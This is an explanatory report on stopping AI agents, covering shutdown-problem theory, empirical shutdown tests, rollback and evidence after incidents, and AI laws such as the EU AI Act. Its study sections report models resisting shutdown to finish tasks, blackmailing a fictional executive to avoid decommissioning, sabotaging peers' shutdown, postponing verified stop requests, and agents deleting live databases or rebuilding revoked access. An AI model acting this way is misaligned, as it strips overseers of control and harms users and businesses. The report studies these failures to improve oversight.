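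Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if it ends up with the behaviour it would have learned without interruptions. Q-learning already has this property. Sarsa needs a small modification, because interruptions change what a robot trained with it tries to do. Perez notes that not every algorithm can be made safely interruptible, and that some learners may come to seek interruptions rather than avoid them.

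The result covers only what an agent learns from past interruptions. It offers no protection against an agent that reads about a planned shutdown and works out how to respond. Most deployed language models don't learn from a stop as it happens, because their weights stay fixed while they work. But if a developer scores every unfinished task as a failure during training, including tasks that an operator deliberately stopped, the training will favour models that keep going.

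### Three theorems about the shutdown button

The philosopher Elliott Thornley defines the shutdown problem as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* (2024) proves three theorems that suggest these requirements conflict.

**The first theorem** says that an agent will try to prevent the pressing of the button if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button stays unpressed. If it prefers what follows a press, it will try to cause one. The theorem has six conditions:

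- The agent's preference between two options does not depend on what else is available.
- If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- It prefers a higher chance of a better result.
- It doesn't mind if probability shifts between results that it values equally.
- It plans by predicting its later choices and working backwards.
- It is indifferent to tampering with the button as such, and cares only about the results.

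An agent with no preference about the button would escape this theorem. **The second theorem** shows that such an agent is hard to build, because an agent that discriminates between options well enough to be useful will often have a preference about the button. The theorem depends on the agent's preferences being complete, meaning that for any two options, it either prefers one or values them exactly equally.

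Suppose an agent that collects coins is indifferent between staying on with 10 coins and shutting down with 8. If staying on would instead leave it with 11 coins, it would prefer staying on, because it prefers 11 coins to 10. It would then have a reason to stop anyone from pressing its shutdown button. To prevent this, a designer would have to make the agent value both options exactly equally in every situation it might meet.

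**The third theorem** concerns patience, which is how much weight the agent gives to later rewards. A patient agent will give up some reward now to control whether someone presses the button later. For example, an agent that values next month's work almost as much as today's might give up a day's work to make sure it can keep working next month. Patience is useful in an agent with long projects, so it is another useful quality that makes shutdown harder.

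Thorstad accepts the first theorem but questions how much it shows about an agent that somebody has asked to stop. A dog would rather eat something disgusting it has picked up, but may prefer to drop it once its owner tells it to. For an AI agent, a shutdown request is also evidence that carrying on could do serious harm. An agent that cares about people's wishes would then fail the sixth condition, because it would mind having tampered with the button after a request.

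This reply works best in the case Thorstad has in mind, where the agent is about to cause a catastrophe and people are urgently telling it so. A request to stop buying gloves includes no such warning. The agent could reasonably think that finishing the order would do little harm, and it would usually be right.

#### No preference between long and short runs

Thornley proposes giving the agent incomplete preferences, so that it prefers one run to another only when both are the same length. It would prefer 10 coins to 8 if both runs lasted an hour, but would have no preference between an hour-long run and a two-hour one, whatever each contained. This differs from valuing them equally, because adding a coin to one run would not make the agent prefer it. If resisting shutdown meant giving up any coins, the agent would have fewer at each length and gain nothing it valued in return.

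Cullen, Thornley and colleagues (2026) trained agents this way on small grids, where an agent moves between squares, collects coins and can press a button that lengthens the run. They rewarded agents for collecting as many coins as possible in a run of a given length and for varying the length at random. Their measure of this neutrality, with Pr(*l*) the probability that the agent chooses length *l*, is:

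$$-\sum_{l}\Pr(l)\log_2 \Pr(l)$$

When a run can be one of two lengths, an agent that chooses each half the time gets the maximum neutrality score of 1, while one that chooses the longer run 90% of the time scores about 0.47. The trained agents came close to the maximum for both neutrality and coins collected relative to the length of the run.

Thorstad objects that ignoring length wastes opportunities. If the short run offers one coin and the long run offers 100, a neutral agent still picks each half the time and averages 50.5 coins. An ordinary agent always presses the button and collects 100. The loss grows with the difference between the two rewards and has no upper limit.

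Some of this loss follows from the design, which is meant to let someone else decide how long the agent runs. The wholesaler could schedule its agent for the longer run. The loss is more serious when nobody can predict how long a job will take and the agent would normally be expected to allow itself enough time.

### Making shutdown the top priority

Another approach is to make obeying a stop command more important than anything else. Benavoli and colleagues show that the penalty for disobedience would have to be infinitely larger than any reward for the task. If an agent loses 1,000 points for ignoring the command, it still scores higher by ignoring it to finish a task worth 1,001, and raising the penalty only raises the reward needed to outweigh it.

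The proposed solution scores obedience and the task separately. The agent first compares its options by whether they obey the stop command, and considers the task only to break ties, just as a dictionary sorts words by their second letter only when the first letters match. Philosophers call this lexical priority. Obedience requires stopping only when the human has given the stop command, so an agent told to carry on obeys by carrying on.

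The main weakness of such a rule is that it is hard to get into an agent. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that a preference that changes with the instruction is hard to learn from examples of people's choices, which is how developers usually teach models what people want. A finite number of examples also cannot show that one thing matters infinitely more than another. Perez adds that their solution relies on the surrounding systems to reach a safe state after the agent stops. And an agent that gave absolute priority to anything resembling a stop command would be easy for an impostor to stop, like the one who got Ash to shut itself down.

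#### An agent whose goal is to be off

Conitzer proposes giving an agent shutdown as its main goal and useful work as its second choice. The agent runs inside two nested sandboxes, a deliberately weak inner one with a shutdown button just outside it and an outer one that is as strong as possible. An agent too weak to leave the inner sandbox settles for the useful work, while one with dangerous abilities gets out and presses the button, shutting itself down.

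For example, designers worried about an agent gaining unrestricted internet access could set up a public web page that shuts the agent down when anyone visits it, and tell the agent about the page. An agent that gained this access would then use it to shut itself down.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter explored an earlier form of the idea in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016). In their mathematical model, whether an agent tries to preserve itself depends on the range of rewards it can receive. They warned that an agent trying to end itself would also be a safety risk, because it might do a lot of damage in the process.

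Conitzer's scheme guarantees safety only under four assumptions:

1. Every dangerous set of abilities comes with an easier way out of the inner sandbox.
2. Abilities grow gradually enough for developers to test an agent that can escape the inner sandbox before they build a dangerous one.
3. That agent really does press the button at once.
4. The developers then stop building stronger agents.

Conitzer recognises that the fourth is the hardest to believe. A company whose new agent keeps switching itself off has no product, and the obvious remedy, strengthening the inner sandbox and trying again, would weaken the safeguard each time. Conitzer also describes how an initial success could lead to a later failure, if people come to depend on a powerful agent that has never found the button and it then finds the button and switches itself off.

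### What models do when told to stop

Models have resisted shutdown most often in tests where it would leave a task unfinished or threaten their own survival. Perez reports that Schlatter and colleagues ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, and that some models interfered with a shutdown in up to 97% of runs to finish an assigned task. In an Anthropic study set in a fictional company, leading models that faced decommissioning tried to blackmail the executive responsible in 79% to 96% of runs.

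The wording of the instructions made a large difference in the first experiment. Thorstad reports that telling models to allow the shutdown cut resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for OpenAI's o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. The strongest instruction, which put shutdown above everything else, cut Grok 4's resistance to 2%. When Google DeepMind researchers repeated the test on three models, resistance disappeared once the instructions explained exactly what complying involved. That suggests some of the original resistance came from confusion about conflicting orders.

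Better wording doesn't fully solve the problem. Schlatter and colleagues found that most models resisted shutdown more when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt, which contains the developer's or deployer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. A deployer would expect the opposite, because the system prompt is supposed to have more authority.

#### Shutting down another agent

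Models have also interfered with the shutdown of other models. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes research on this behaviour at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz, where researchers called it "peer preservation". The behaviour does not establish that the models are loyal to each other, although the name suggests it. Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) says the models may have been mimicking human social behaviour, and quotes the researcher Peter Wallich's view that "models are just doing weird things".

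A larger study from the universities of Stuttgart and Oxford followed in September 2026. Across 17 models, agents sabotaged a partner's shutdown in 38.3% of runs, compared with 8.4% of control runs, according to etailment's *KI-Agenten sabotieren Abschaltung in 38,3 Prozent der Versuche* (2026). The researchers gave the agents no task to finish, only an instruction to explore their surroundings. Thilo Hagendorff led the research, according to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *KI-Agenten sabotieren ihre eigene Abschaltung und sprechen von Mord* (2026). That article's headline refers to agents sabotaging "their own" shutdown, but the 38.3% figure is for sabotage of a partner's shutdown.

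Sabotage was more common when the shutdown seemed final and when more agents took part. Forbidding sabotage only partly prevented it. Presenting shutdown as routine reduced sabotage considerably, and giving the agents an unrelated task nearly eliminated it. Most working agents have a task, so the 38.3% probably overstates the risk in ordinary use. But the rate rose again when the task itself triggered the shutdown. An agent that supervises others and stops them if they misbehave is in that situation, so a company would be wiser to give that job to a simple script.

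#### Ordinary work

Resistance is less common in more ordinary settings. *The Shadow Self* (Chen et al., 2026) tested 21 agents in realistic scenarios without attackers or malicious instructions. Perez reports that resisting shutdown was among the least common motives for misbehaviour, at 15.8%, compared with 26.0% for avoiding effort. However, the scenarios were designed to reveal misbehaviour, and nobody knows how often agents resist shutdown in everyday use.

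In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested models in a setting closer to everyday use. They took records of agents doing programming work, inserted a stop request partway through, and observed how seven current models responded. The request might be a plain "stop now", a notice that the task was cancelled, or a warning that the budget was nearly spent. The model could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its trusted operator.

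Across 63,000 tests, models postponed stopping, refused to stop or carried on with the work in 0.8% of cases on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on another, and 1.4% in recorded sessions with real developers. Some of these failures were harmless mix-ups. In the developer sessions, 18.5% of the failures came from models that agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone.

The table shows results for the set of tasks with the highest rate. Its last column comes from a separate test, in which the request was hidden in a file or database result that the model read while working. Stopping in that test is a mistake, because an attacker could have planted the text.

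| Model | Did not stop, signature check available | Did not stop, no way to check | Wrongly stopped by planted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

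Without a signature, models tend either to obey planted stop requests or to ignore genuine ones. Gemini usually stopped for genuine requests, but also for most planted ones. Fable 5 ignored nearly all the planted requests and almost a quarter of the genuine ones. When Fable 5 had a signature to check, it obeyed every genuine request on these tasks. Much of what looks like resistance may therefore be reasonable doubt about who is asking, and a deployer can reduce that doubt by signing its stop commands.

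Models did not always comply with signed requests. In the developer sessions, about 61% of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some models said the task came first or was nearly finished. Kimi K3 confirmed one shutdown request, then postponed it because its completed fix was still "unsubmitted". After a budget warning told it to stop immediately, it wrote that it needed to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". This behavior looks like a tendency to overvalue finishing tasks, which training could produce, and shows no sign of a wish to survive.

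Biyani and colleagues also asked two other models to judge whether each transcript came from a test. The developer sessions scored 0.79 on average, about the same as real user sessions (0.81), while both sets of programming tasks scored around 0.95 or higher. The developer sessions' 1.4% failure rate is therefore the most believable of the three. However, the experiment covered only programming and only obedience to a request that had already arrived, so an agent that talked its operator out of making the request would not have counted as a failure.

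### Asking the agent and stopping it anyway

Developers do tell their models to accept shutdown. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models, which THE Journal described in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. The draft ranks human control above a model's capability, autonomy and task completion. A model must accept shutdown, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. The second requirement addresses the reasons Kimi gave for carrying on. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

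A code like this describes how a model should behave, and training has to produce that behaviour. This differs from a company's commitment to keep its systems stoppable. Perez found no such design commitment in the safety frameworks of leading developers, and no provision for halting a model that is already running.

Even if training works very well, a request to stop is a poor emergency control. If a company sent one to 1,000 agents and saw the same 1.4% failure rate as in the developer sessions, about 14 agents would keep running. Those 14 would probably not be a random selection, because an agent that has started ignoring limits on its work is more likely than the others to ignore an order to stop. The request may therefore fail most often with the agents the company most needs to stop. The agents that broke into Hugging Face rebuilt their access when defenders cut it off, so it would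 have been unwise to rely on them to obey a request to stop.

Controls such as revoking a credential do not need the agent's cooperation. They also let the deployer act in an emergency without first working out whether the agent is resisting or has only misunderstood.

Corrigibility is still worth having because outside controls can miss a sub-agent or a scheduled job that a cooperative agent would report. The wholesaler could first revoke the purchasing agent's ordering and email credentials, then send it a signed request to stop and list anything it has left running. The wholesaler might give the agent one minute to answer, then shut down the server regardless of the response and check the list against its own records.

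## Undoing harm and restarting after a shutdown

Shutting down the wholesaler's purchasing agent doesn't cancel the twelve orders the supplier has already accepted. A shutdown only affects what an agent can do next. The emails the agent sent are still in people's inboxes, the money it paid is in other companies' accounts, and staff may already be relying on records it altered. How much of this anyone can repair depends largely on what the deployer set up before the agent started.

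### What can be undone

Actions fall into three groups:

- After a reversible action, someone can restore exactly what was there before, such as the old text of a private document.
- After a compensable action, someone can only offset the effect. Cancelling a hotel room returns most of the money, but the hotel keeps a fee.
- After an irreversible action, no later step restores or offsets the effect. If an agent emails a patient's diagnosis to a stranger, deleting the message does not make the stranger forget it.

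*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for exact restoration. Somebody must have a complete record of the earlier state, the person or agent responsible for the change must be able to reverse it without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on it. Small actions can fail the second requirement. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) described an AI assistant that removed another customer from a gym's waiting list to fulfil its user's request and could not reverse the change.

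Waghmare and Sufi also classified 536 tools that agents use. Of the 203 that change anything, they labelled 115 (57%) irreversible and only 31 exactly restorable. These labels are rough. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with an AI system's help, only 75 of the new ratings matched the old ones, and 67 rated the tool as harder to undo. One difficulty is that the same action can be reversible in one setting and not in another. In their tests, reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved text in a simple text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari.

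### Backups, delays and compensating transactions

A rollback returns data or a system to its state before the agent acted, usually from a backup. It also discards any changes made since that backup. Perez recommends that institutions keep offline copies of essential records, where an agent cannot alter or delete them, and test that the copies restore properly.

Delaying an action makes it reversible for a while, but this helps only if someone notices the problem before the delay ends. Perez proposes that the law require a delay for certain actions. For example, a bank would hold a transfer before settling it, a deleted file would stay recoverable, or a message would go out only after a wait. The rule would cover only actions harmful enough to justify the delay, with exceptions where waiting is dangerous.

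Compensable actions need a compensating transaction, a later action that offsets the earlier one. *Revisable by Design* (2026) traces the idea to a 1987 database paper by Garcia-Molina and Salem, who used the term "saga" for a series of steps, each with a matching operation that reverses its effects. This lets a program back out of a long job without locking every record until the job ends.

Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, adapted this for agents. Suppose an agent books a flight and a hotel, but the car booking fails. Their software has logged every tool call, and it responds in this order:

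1. It retries the car booking, unless the error looks permanent.
2. It asks a model to find an alternative tool that could do the job.
3. If that fails too, it works backwards through the log, looks up the matching action for each step ("cancel flight" for "book flight") and carries it out with the original confirmation number.
4. It tells the agent what it has undone, so that the agent can decide what to do next.

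On complex problems this was at least 1.5 to 8 times more efficient, in both time and model use, than having a model plan the recovery. The design is dangerous in one respect, because if the software finds no matching action for a tool, it treats the tool as having had no side effects. Perera and colleagues acknowledge that this simplification may need more work. Waghmare and Sufi's classifier instead treats any action it doesn't recognise as irreversible, which is much safer for a payment tool.

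### A trip, a payment and a missing file

Suppose an agent is arranging a company's stand at a trade fair. It books travel for £900, pays a supplier £1,800 to hire display panels, and deletes a shared planning file it has mistaken for a duplicate. A manager then notices that the agent has the wrong dates and stops it.

| Action | Repair | What the company still loses |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted the planning file | Restore last night's backup | This morning's changes to the file |
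| Paid the supplier £1,800 | Ask the supplier for a refund | £200 for work already done, and the use of the money for a week |
| Booked travel for £900 | Cancel the bookings | £120 in fees |

The table lists the actions from last to first, the usual order for repairs because later actions may depend on earlier ones. This order also helps here because the planning file contains the booking references. But if the hotel stops accepting free cancellations at noon, the manager should call the hotel first.

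Restoring a deleted file from a backup can overwrite newer work, because a colleague may have noticed that the file was missing and started a new one under the same name. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with files that someone had edited after the agent did. Restoring the whole file erased the later edit in all eight cases. A merge that compared the versions removed only the agent's change when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, and left the decision to a person when both were on the same line.

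Restoring the agent itself can lead it to repeat an action. If engineers return it to a checkpoint from before the payment, its history will not include the payment, and it may pay the supplier again. They should therefore give both the restored agent and the manager a list of everything the agent did that has not been undone. *Task-State Governance* (2026) describes a system that shows the user a preview of a rollback and marks the effects it cannot reverse.

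### Data that agents deleted

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent made by the company Replit. During a freeze meant to prevent changes, the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. According to Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025), the agent told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data manually. Replit then separated its customers' test databases from their live ones and improved its rollback system.

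A similar deletion in April 2026 caused other companies to lose business. A coding agent called Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working for PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. Abdelwahab, writing for the cloud host Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the agent found a key to PocketOS's whole Railway account on the user's computer and used it to delete the live database. Railway would have kept the data for 48 hours if it had been deleted through the website, but the API deleted it immediately and made the backups look unavailable.

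Railway at first indicated that it could not recover anything, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), but it had restored the data by 27 April, three days after the deletion. It now delays all deletions by 48 hours, however the request arrives.

In both cases the first report that the data was gone turned out to be wrong, so it is worth checking every backup before giving up. But backups can also fail. In October 2026 an agent reportedly deleted the finished edit of a Swedish television series weeks before its release. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, the backup system had failed too, so the producers had to edit the whole season again from the raw footage. The broadcaster, TV4, blamed "the human factor" rather than AI.

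### Rollbacks that need other companies

After an agent causes harm, a company can restore its own files, but it needs others, such as an airline or a supplier, to return its money. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan and colleagues, 2025) proposes "rollback infrastructure", meaning tools that void or undo an agent's actions and a way for people to request this. Banks already void fraudulent transactions, and social media companies take down posts. Chan and colleagues suggest that two people could let their agents trade on the condition that a neutral monitor can reverse the deal if one agent has bypassed the other's safeguards.

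Merchants may resist rollbacks, because they cannot predict demand if customers' agents keep reversing orders. Governments could then step in, as the United States did when it gave consumers the right to dispute fraudulent credit card charges. Easy rollbacks could also make developers and users careless, since someone else would pay for their mistakes. Chan and colleagues suggest charging users an insurance premium or part of each loss. Carelessness is a more serious concern with refunds than with delayed deletions, which only require the host to store the data for two days.

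Developers have since built rollback tools mostly for the computers agents work on. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* describes checkpoints of a project's code, its database and the agent's memory, which a user can restore with one click. DAPLab's *StateFork* (2026) introduces free software that does something similar for a whole computing environment, including files and running programs. Neither tool can recall a payment or an email the agent has already sent.

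Even this kind of rollback is rare. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. One reason may be that rollback is the most demanding of the six interventions described in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026). The agent program has to save its state as it runs, and every outside service has to offer a way to compensate for each action.

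### Keeping the evidence

Before repairing anything, someone should save a record of what happened. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends logs that include the model's instructions, any outside text it read, its written reasoning and its actions, with timestamps and an identifier for the model. Investigators also need to know which credential the agent used for each action. The company can revoke a credential immediately and still record which one it was.

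Some of the evidence investigators need disappears within seconds. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, advise collecting evidence in the order it will vanish: first the text the model is currently working on and data in transit, then logs, then the model itself. Ending the agent program erases anything it held only in memory. Deleting its rented server destroys the logs stored there, and restoring a backup over a damaged system can overwrite traces of the damage.

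If an agent is still deleting a database, the engineer should revoke its database credential before copying anything. Some hosts can also freeze a server, which halts the agent without clearing its memory.

A panicking user can often delete an agent's logs easily. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) examined OpenClaw, an agent that people install on their own computers, and found that the most useful evidence was its session transcripts, which record its reasoning and tool calls. OpenClaw normally keeps nearly all its data in one hidden folder, so a user who deletes that folder to get rid of the agent probably deletes the transcripts too.

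Routine procedures can also destroy evidence. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum*, a standard for Australian government bodies, calls for removing or repurposing an agent's logs and memory when the agent goes out of service. After an incident, staff should do this only once investigators have copies. ASD's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) recommends holding any request to delete logs until a person has approved it.

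The exact version of the model is harder to preserve, because most deployers never have a copy. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that a developer can update a model without telling its customers, and that outsiders cannot reliably prove which version produced an output. The deployer should therefore ask the developer early on to keep the version involved.

### People who depended on the agent

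Losing a system that people rely on is harmful whether an agent deletes it or an engineer shuts it down. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reported that after the PocketOS deletion, some car rental firms could not find the records of customers who had arrived to collect their cars. Deliberately shutting down the same database would have caused the same problem.

Perez argues that some stops will fail and others will be disruptive, so the law should prepare for both. While an AI system is out of action, hospitals, banks and utilities would have a duty to keep essential services running at a minimum level set for each sector. These services might include triage in a hospital or payment authorisation in a bank. Perez finds no such duty in existing continuity rules, which require emergency plans but not the ability to deliver the service without AI. The authority that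 orders shutdowns would also need a fallback plan, in case it relies on the system it wants to stop.

Maintaining a minimum service takes far fewer staff than fully replacing the agent. A hospital's agent might handle 400 appointment requests a day, 40 of them urgent. If each takes a clerk six minutes, handling them all would take 40 hours of work a day, or five clerks. Two clerks could handle every urgent request and 120 others. The remaining 240 would wait, and after three days the backlog would be 720. This delay would be unpleasant but probably safe, provided the clerks can tell which requests are urgent and have a patient list that works without the agent.

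Physical equipment needs a simpler fallback. Perez would require manufacturers to fit agent-controlled equipment with a clearly marked manual control that anyone present can use to stop it safely without a password, so the child beside the overheating oven could turn it off.

Shutting down only part of an agent can also reduce disruption for the people who depend on it. ASD recommends designing agents so that some functions keep working when others fail. For example, PocketOS could have removed its agent's ability to delete anything while still letting it read reservations.

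### Deciding to restart

A backlog creates pressure to restart quickly, but restarting before anyone understands the fault can repeat the harm. OpenAI found this after it resumed its cyber tests in July.

Diagnosis should cover more than the model. The PocketOS deletion had at least three causes: the agent chose to delete the database, a key with far too much access was stored on the computer, and Railway's interface carried out the request at once. Switching to another model would have left the last two in place.

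The fix then needs testing, and fixes to a model are hard to test because it can respond differently to the same input. Suppose a fault appears in 2% of runs. If the fix does nothing, the chance that *n* test runs in a row all go well is still

$$0.98^n$$

A fault that occurs in 2% of runs has a 98% chance of not appearing in one test run and a 67% chance of not appearing in 20. Getting that chance below 5% takes about 150 runs. Testing a limit outside the model is much easier. An engineer can try to delete a test database with the agent's new, narrower key and see whether the host blocks the deletion.

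Someone also has to approve the restart. Perez found no AI law or policy specifying who may authorise a return to service or on what evidence, and proposes that every emergency stop order name the conditions for resuming and who can certify them. Inside a company, the decision should belong to a named person who has seen the diagnosis and the test results and is free to refuse. A manager whose department loses money while the agent is off is a poor choice.

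Even a well-tested fix can fail in real use, so the agent should get its powers back gradually, as Claude Fable 5's users regained access in stages after the June order. ASD recommends this approach for new agents, with regular evaluation to decide when to extend their access and when to reduce it. For the trade-fair agent, the stages might be:

| Stage | What the agent may do | When it moves on |
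|---|---|---|
| 1 | Draft bookings and payments for staff to carry out | After 150 drafts with the right dates |
| 2 | Book refundable travel up to £500, with approval for every payment | After a month without a serious error |
| 3 | Pay known suppliers up to a daily cap, and delete files that stay recoverable for 48 hours | It stays here |

If the agent gets the dates wrong again at stage 2, the company loses at most a few cancellation fees, and the agent goes back to drafting. The company may also find that drafting was the useful part and keep the agent at that stage.

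## What AI laws in force require about stopping

The trade-fair company decided for itself when to stop its agent and how to restart it. Few AI laws would have required it to do either. Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that only seven contain a binding requirement to stop something. Three cover stopping an AI system while it is running, and the other four cover stopping a service or one customer's use of a system.

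The forty instruments come mainly from the United States, the EU, China, Korea and Vietnam, and also include international codes, technical standards and the safety policies of leading developers. Perez chose instruments whose main purpose is to govern AI, which excluded laws on older activities that now involve AI and laws that ban a particular output, such as deepfakes.

These choices somewhat understate what the law provides for stopping AI systems. Texas traffic law, for example, requires a state department to suspend, cancel or restrict the authorisation of a self-driving vehicle that is not safe to operate. This is a power to stop an AI system, but the count leaves it out. Perez also counted thirteen American statutes on companion chatbots separately, although all of them address the same problem (users in distress) and none requires a stop. Counting them as one would make the result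 seven in 28, which is still only a quarter.

### Three ways to require a stop

A law can require the supplier to build in a stop control, require a company to stop the system under certain conditions, or let an official order a stop. Each is weak without the others. The escalator at Davis station had a stop button, but nobody pressed it. If the supplier never built a control, a company may be unable to stop its agent even if the law or an official orders it to.

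| Law | Built-in control | Company's duty to stop | Official power |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Required for high-risk systems | Deployers suspend use, providers correct or disable | Withdrawal or recall |
| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | Recommended at most | Only on request | Any central agency can request an emergency shutdown |
| Korea, Framework Act on AI | None | None stated | The minister can order a company to end a violation |
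| Vietnam, Law on AI | None | After a serious incident | Suspension or recall |
| China, generative AI measures (2023) | None | Stop producing and sending illegal content | Suspension of the service |
| China, human-like AI measures (2026) | None | Limit or stop the service after a major security threat | An order to stop the service |
| California AI Transparency Act | None | Revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours | A lawsuit for an injunction |

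Under the California law on labelling AI output, if a business customer alters a licensed system so that it can no longer mark its output as machine-made, the supplier must revoke the licence. That customer must stop using the system, but other customers' copies keep running. Oddly, this labelling rule is the closest American AI law comes to a binding requirement to stop an AI system.

No law in the survey covers the servers an agent runs on, the processors or the power supply. These are three of the six places where someone could halt the wholesaler's purchasing agent.

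### The EU AI Act, and when it applies

The AI Act has the most detailed rules of the seven, most of which apply only to "high-risk" uses, such as analysing CVs, marking school exams and assessing loan applications (Euronews, 2025). The Act's "provider" is the company that supplies the system, and that company may not have trained the model.

| Provision | Who acts | What it requires or allows | Applies from |
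|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14(4)(e) | Provider | Build in a stop control for the person overseeing the system | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 20 | Provider | Correct, disable, withdraw or recall a system it has reason to think breaks the Act | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 26(5) | Deployer | Suspend use on having reason to think the system presents a risk | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 79 | National authority | Evaluate a risky system and order its correction, withdrawal or recall | 2 August 2026 |
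| Article 82 | National authority | Require measures against a high-risk system that obeys the Act but is still dangerous | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 83 | National authority | Restrict or recall a high-risk system over missing formalities | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 93 | European Commission | Have a general-purpose model restricted, withdrawn or recalled | 2 August 2026 |

The stop control must bring the system to a halt "in a safe state", a phrase the Act does not define. The provider must also describe its oversight measures in the instructions for use. The control is for the deployer's staff, and no public authority has the power to operate it.

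National authorities instead have powers over AI systems as products, much like their powers under older EU law to have toys or electrical appliances taken off the market. Under Article 79, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79*, an authority that finds a breach gives the company at most 15 working days to fix, withdraw or recall the system. If the company doesn't, the authority restricts the system or removes it from the market. The Act's definition of "recall" includes disabling a system already in use, which is how the authority's powers extend to a running agent.

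The European Commission's *Article 83* covers formal failings, including a missing safety mark, missing technical documents and a failure to register the system. An authority could therefore have a harmless agent recalled because its provider ignored repeated demands for paperwork.

The European Commission "may request" that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, the kind that developers sell for many uses, according to the Commission's *Article 93*. Perez points out that the request binds in practice, because refusing it can bring a fine of 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provider can also offer to reduce the risk in another way, and the Commission can make that offer binding and close the case. The Commission's power to make these requests took effect on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 93*.

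The Act's best-known provision on stopping AI, the stop button requirement, does not apply yet. It was due to apply from August 2026, along with the duties in Articles 20 and 26. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved all three to the dates in the table because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* lists employment among the uses with the December 2027 date. For AI that is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, the date is 2 August 2028. For machinery, the Commission must add similar requirements to separate rules by that date.

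The delay also weakens the powers already in force. Articles 82 and 83 concern high-risk systems, but the rules that determine which systems are high-risk have been postponed. Under Article 79, authorities can check any AI system that presents a risk against the Act's requirements, but most of those relevant to a hiring agent don't apply yet. Until December 2027, authorities can probably use this power mainly against breaches of rules that already apply, such as the bans on certain practices.

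The Act's high-risk rules will not cover a system that was on the market before the new date unless its design changes significantly, though public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030. A provider that starts selling a hiring agent in November 2027 could keep selling the same type afterwards without a stop button. This exception may be narrower for agents than for other software, since providers often replace the model inside them. The amendment does not settle whether a new model counts as a significant change in design.

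### A hiring agent that starts rejecting people unlawfully

Suppose a retailer in the EU uses an agent to screen 200 job applications a day. A software firm supplies the agent, which runs on another developer's model. The firm first sold the agent in January 2028, so the postponed rules apply. In March, after an update, the agent starts rejecting almost every applicant over 50.

The Act then requires or allows the following steps, roughly in this order:

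1. The recruiter who oversees the agent notices the pattern and uses the stop control.
2. The retailer suspends its use of the agent. Breaching EU law that protects fundamental rights counts as a "serious incident", so the retailer immediately informs the software firm, then any importer or distributor and the national authority.
3. The software firm corrects or disables the agent for all its customers, and tells them why.
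4. The software firm reports the incident to the authority as soon as it finds a likely link to the agent, and at most 15 days after it or the retailer became aware of the problem.
5. It investigates. Before altering the agent in a way that could hide the cause, it has to inform the authority.
6. The authority tells the public body responsible for equality law, and takes appropriate measures within seven days of the report.
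7. If the agent still breaks the rules, the authority can use Article 79 to order a correction or recall, then enforce it.

The deadlines in steps 4 to 6 come from the European Commission's *Article 73*. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* says the authority's measures may include a recall. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* says that under the Commission's draft guidance, the software firm's reporting duties pass to the retailer if the firm doesn't answer the retailer within 24 hours.

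The number of people the agent harms depends almost entirely on the first two steps. If the recruiter stops it on the first day, it has processed at most 200 applications. If the retailer keeps using it and the authority learns of the problem only from a report on day 15, the agent could process 4,400 applications before the authority has to act on day 22. Besides the time the evaluation takes, an order under Article 79 could allow three more weeks, enough for the agent to process another 4,200. None of these steps by itself reopens the rejected applications.

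The retailer's duty to suspend covers only risks that arise when it uses the system according to the provider's instructions. If the retailer had ignored the instructions and told the agent to prefer "digital natives", the duty would not apply on a literal reading. A retailer that misused the agent would then have a weaker duty under the AI Act to switch it off than one that used it properly, though it would still have to report the incident, and equality law would still forbid the rejections.

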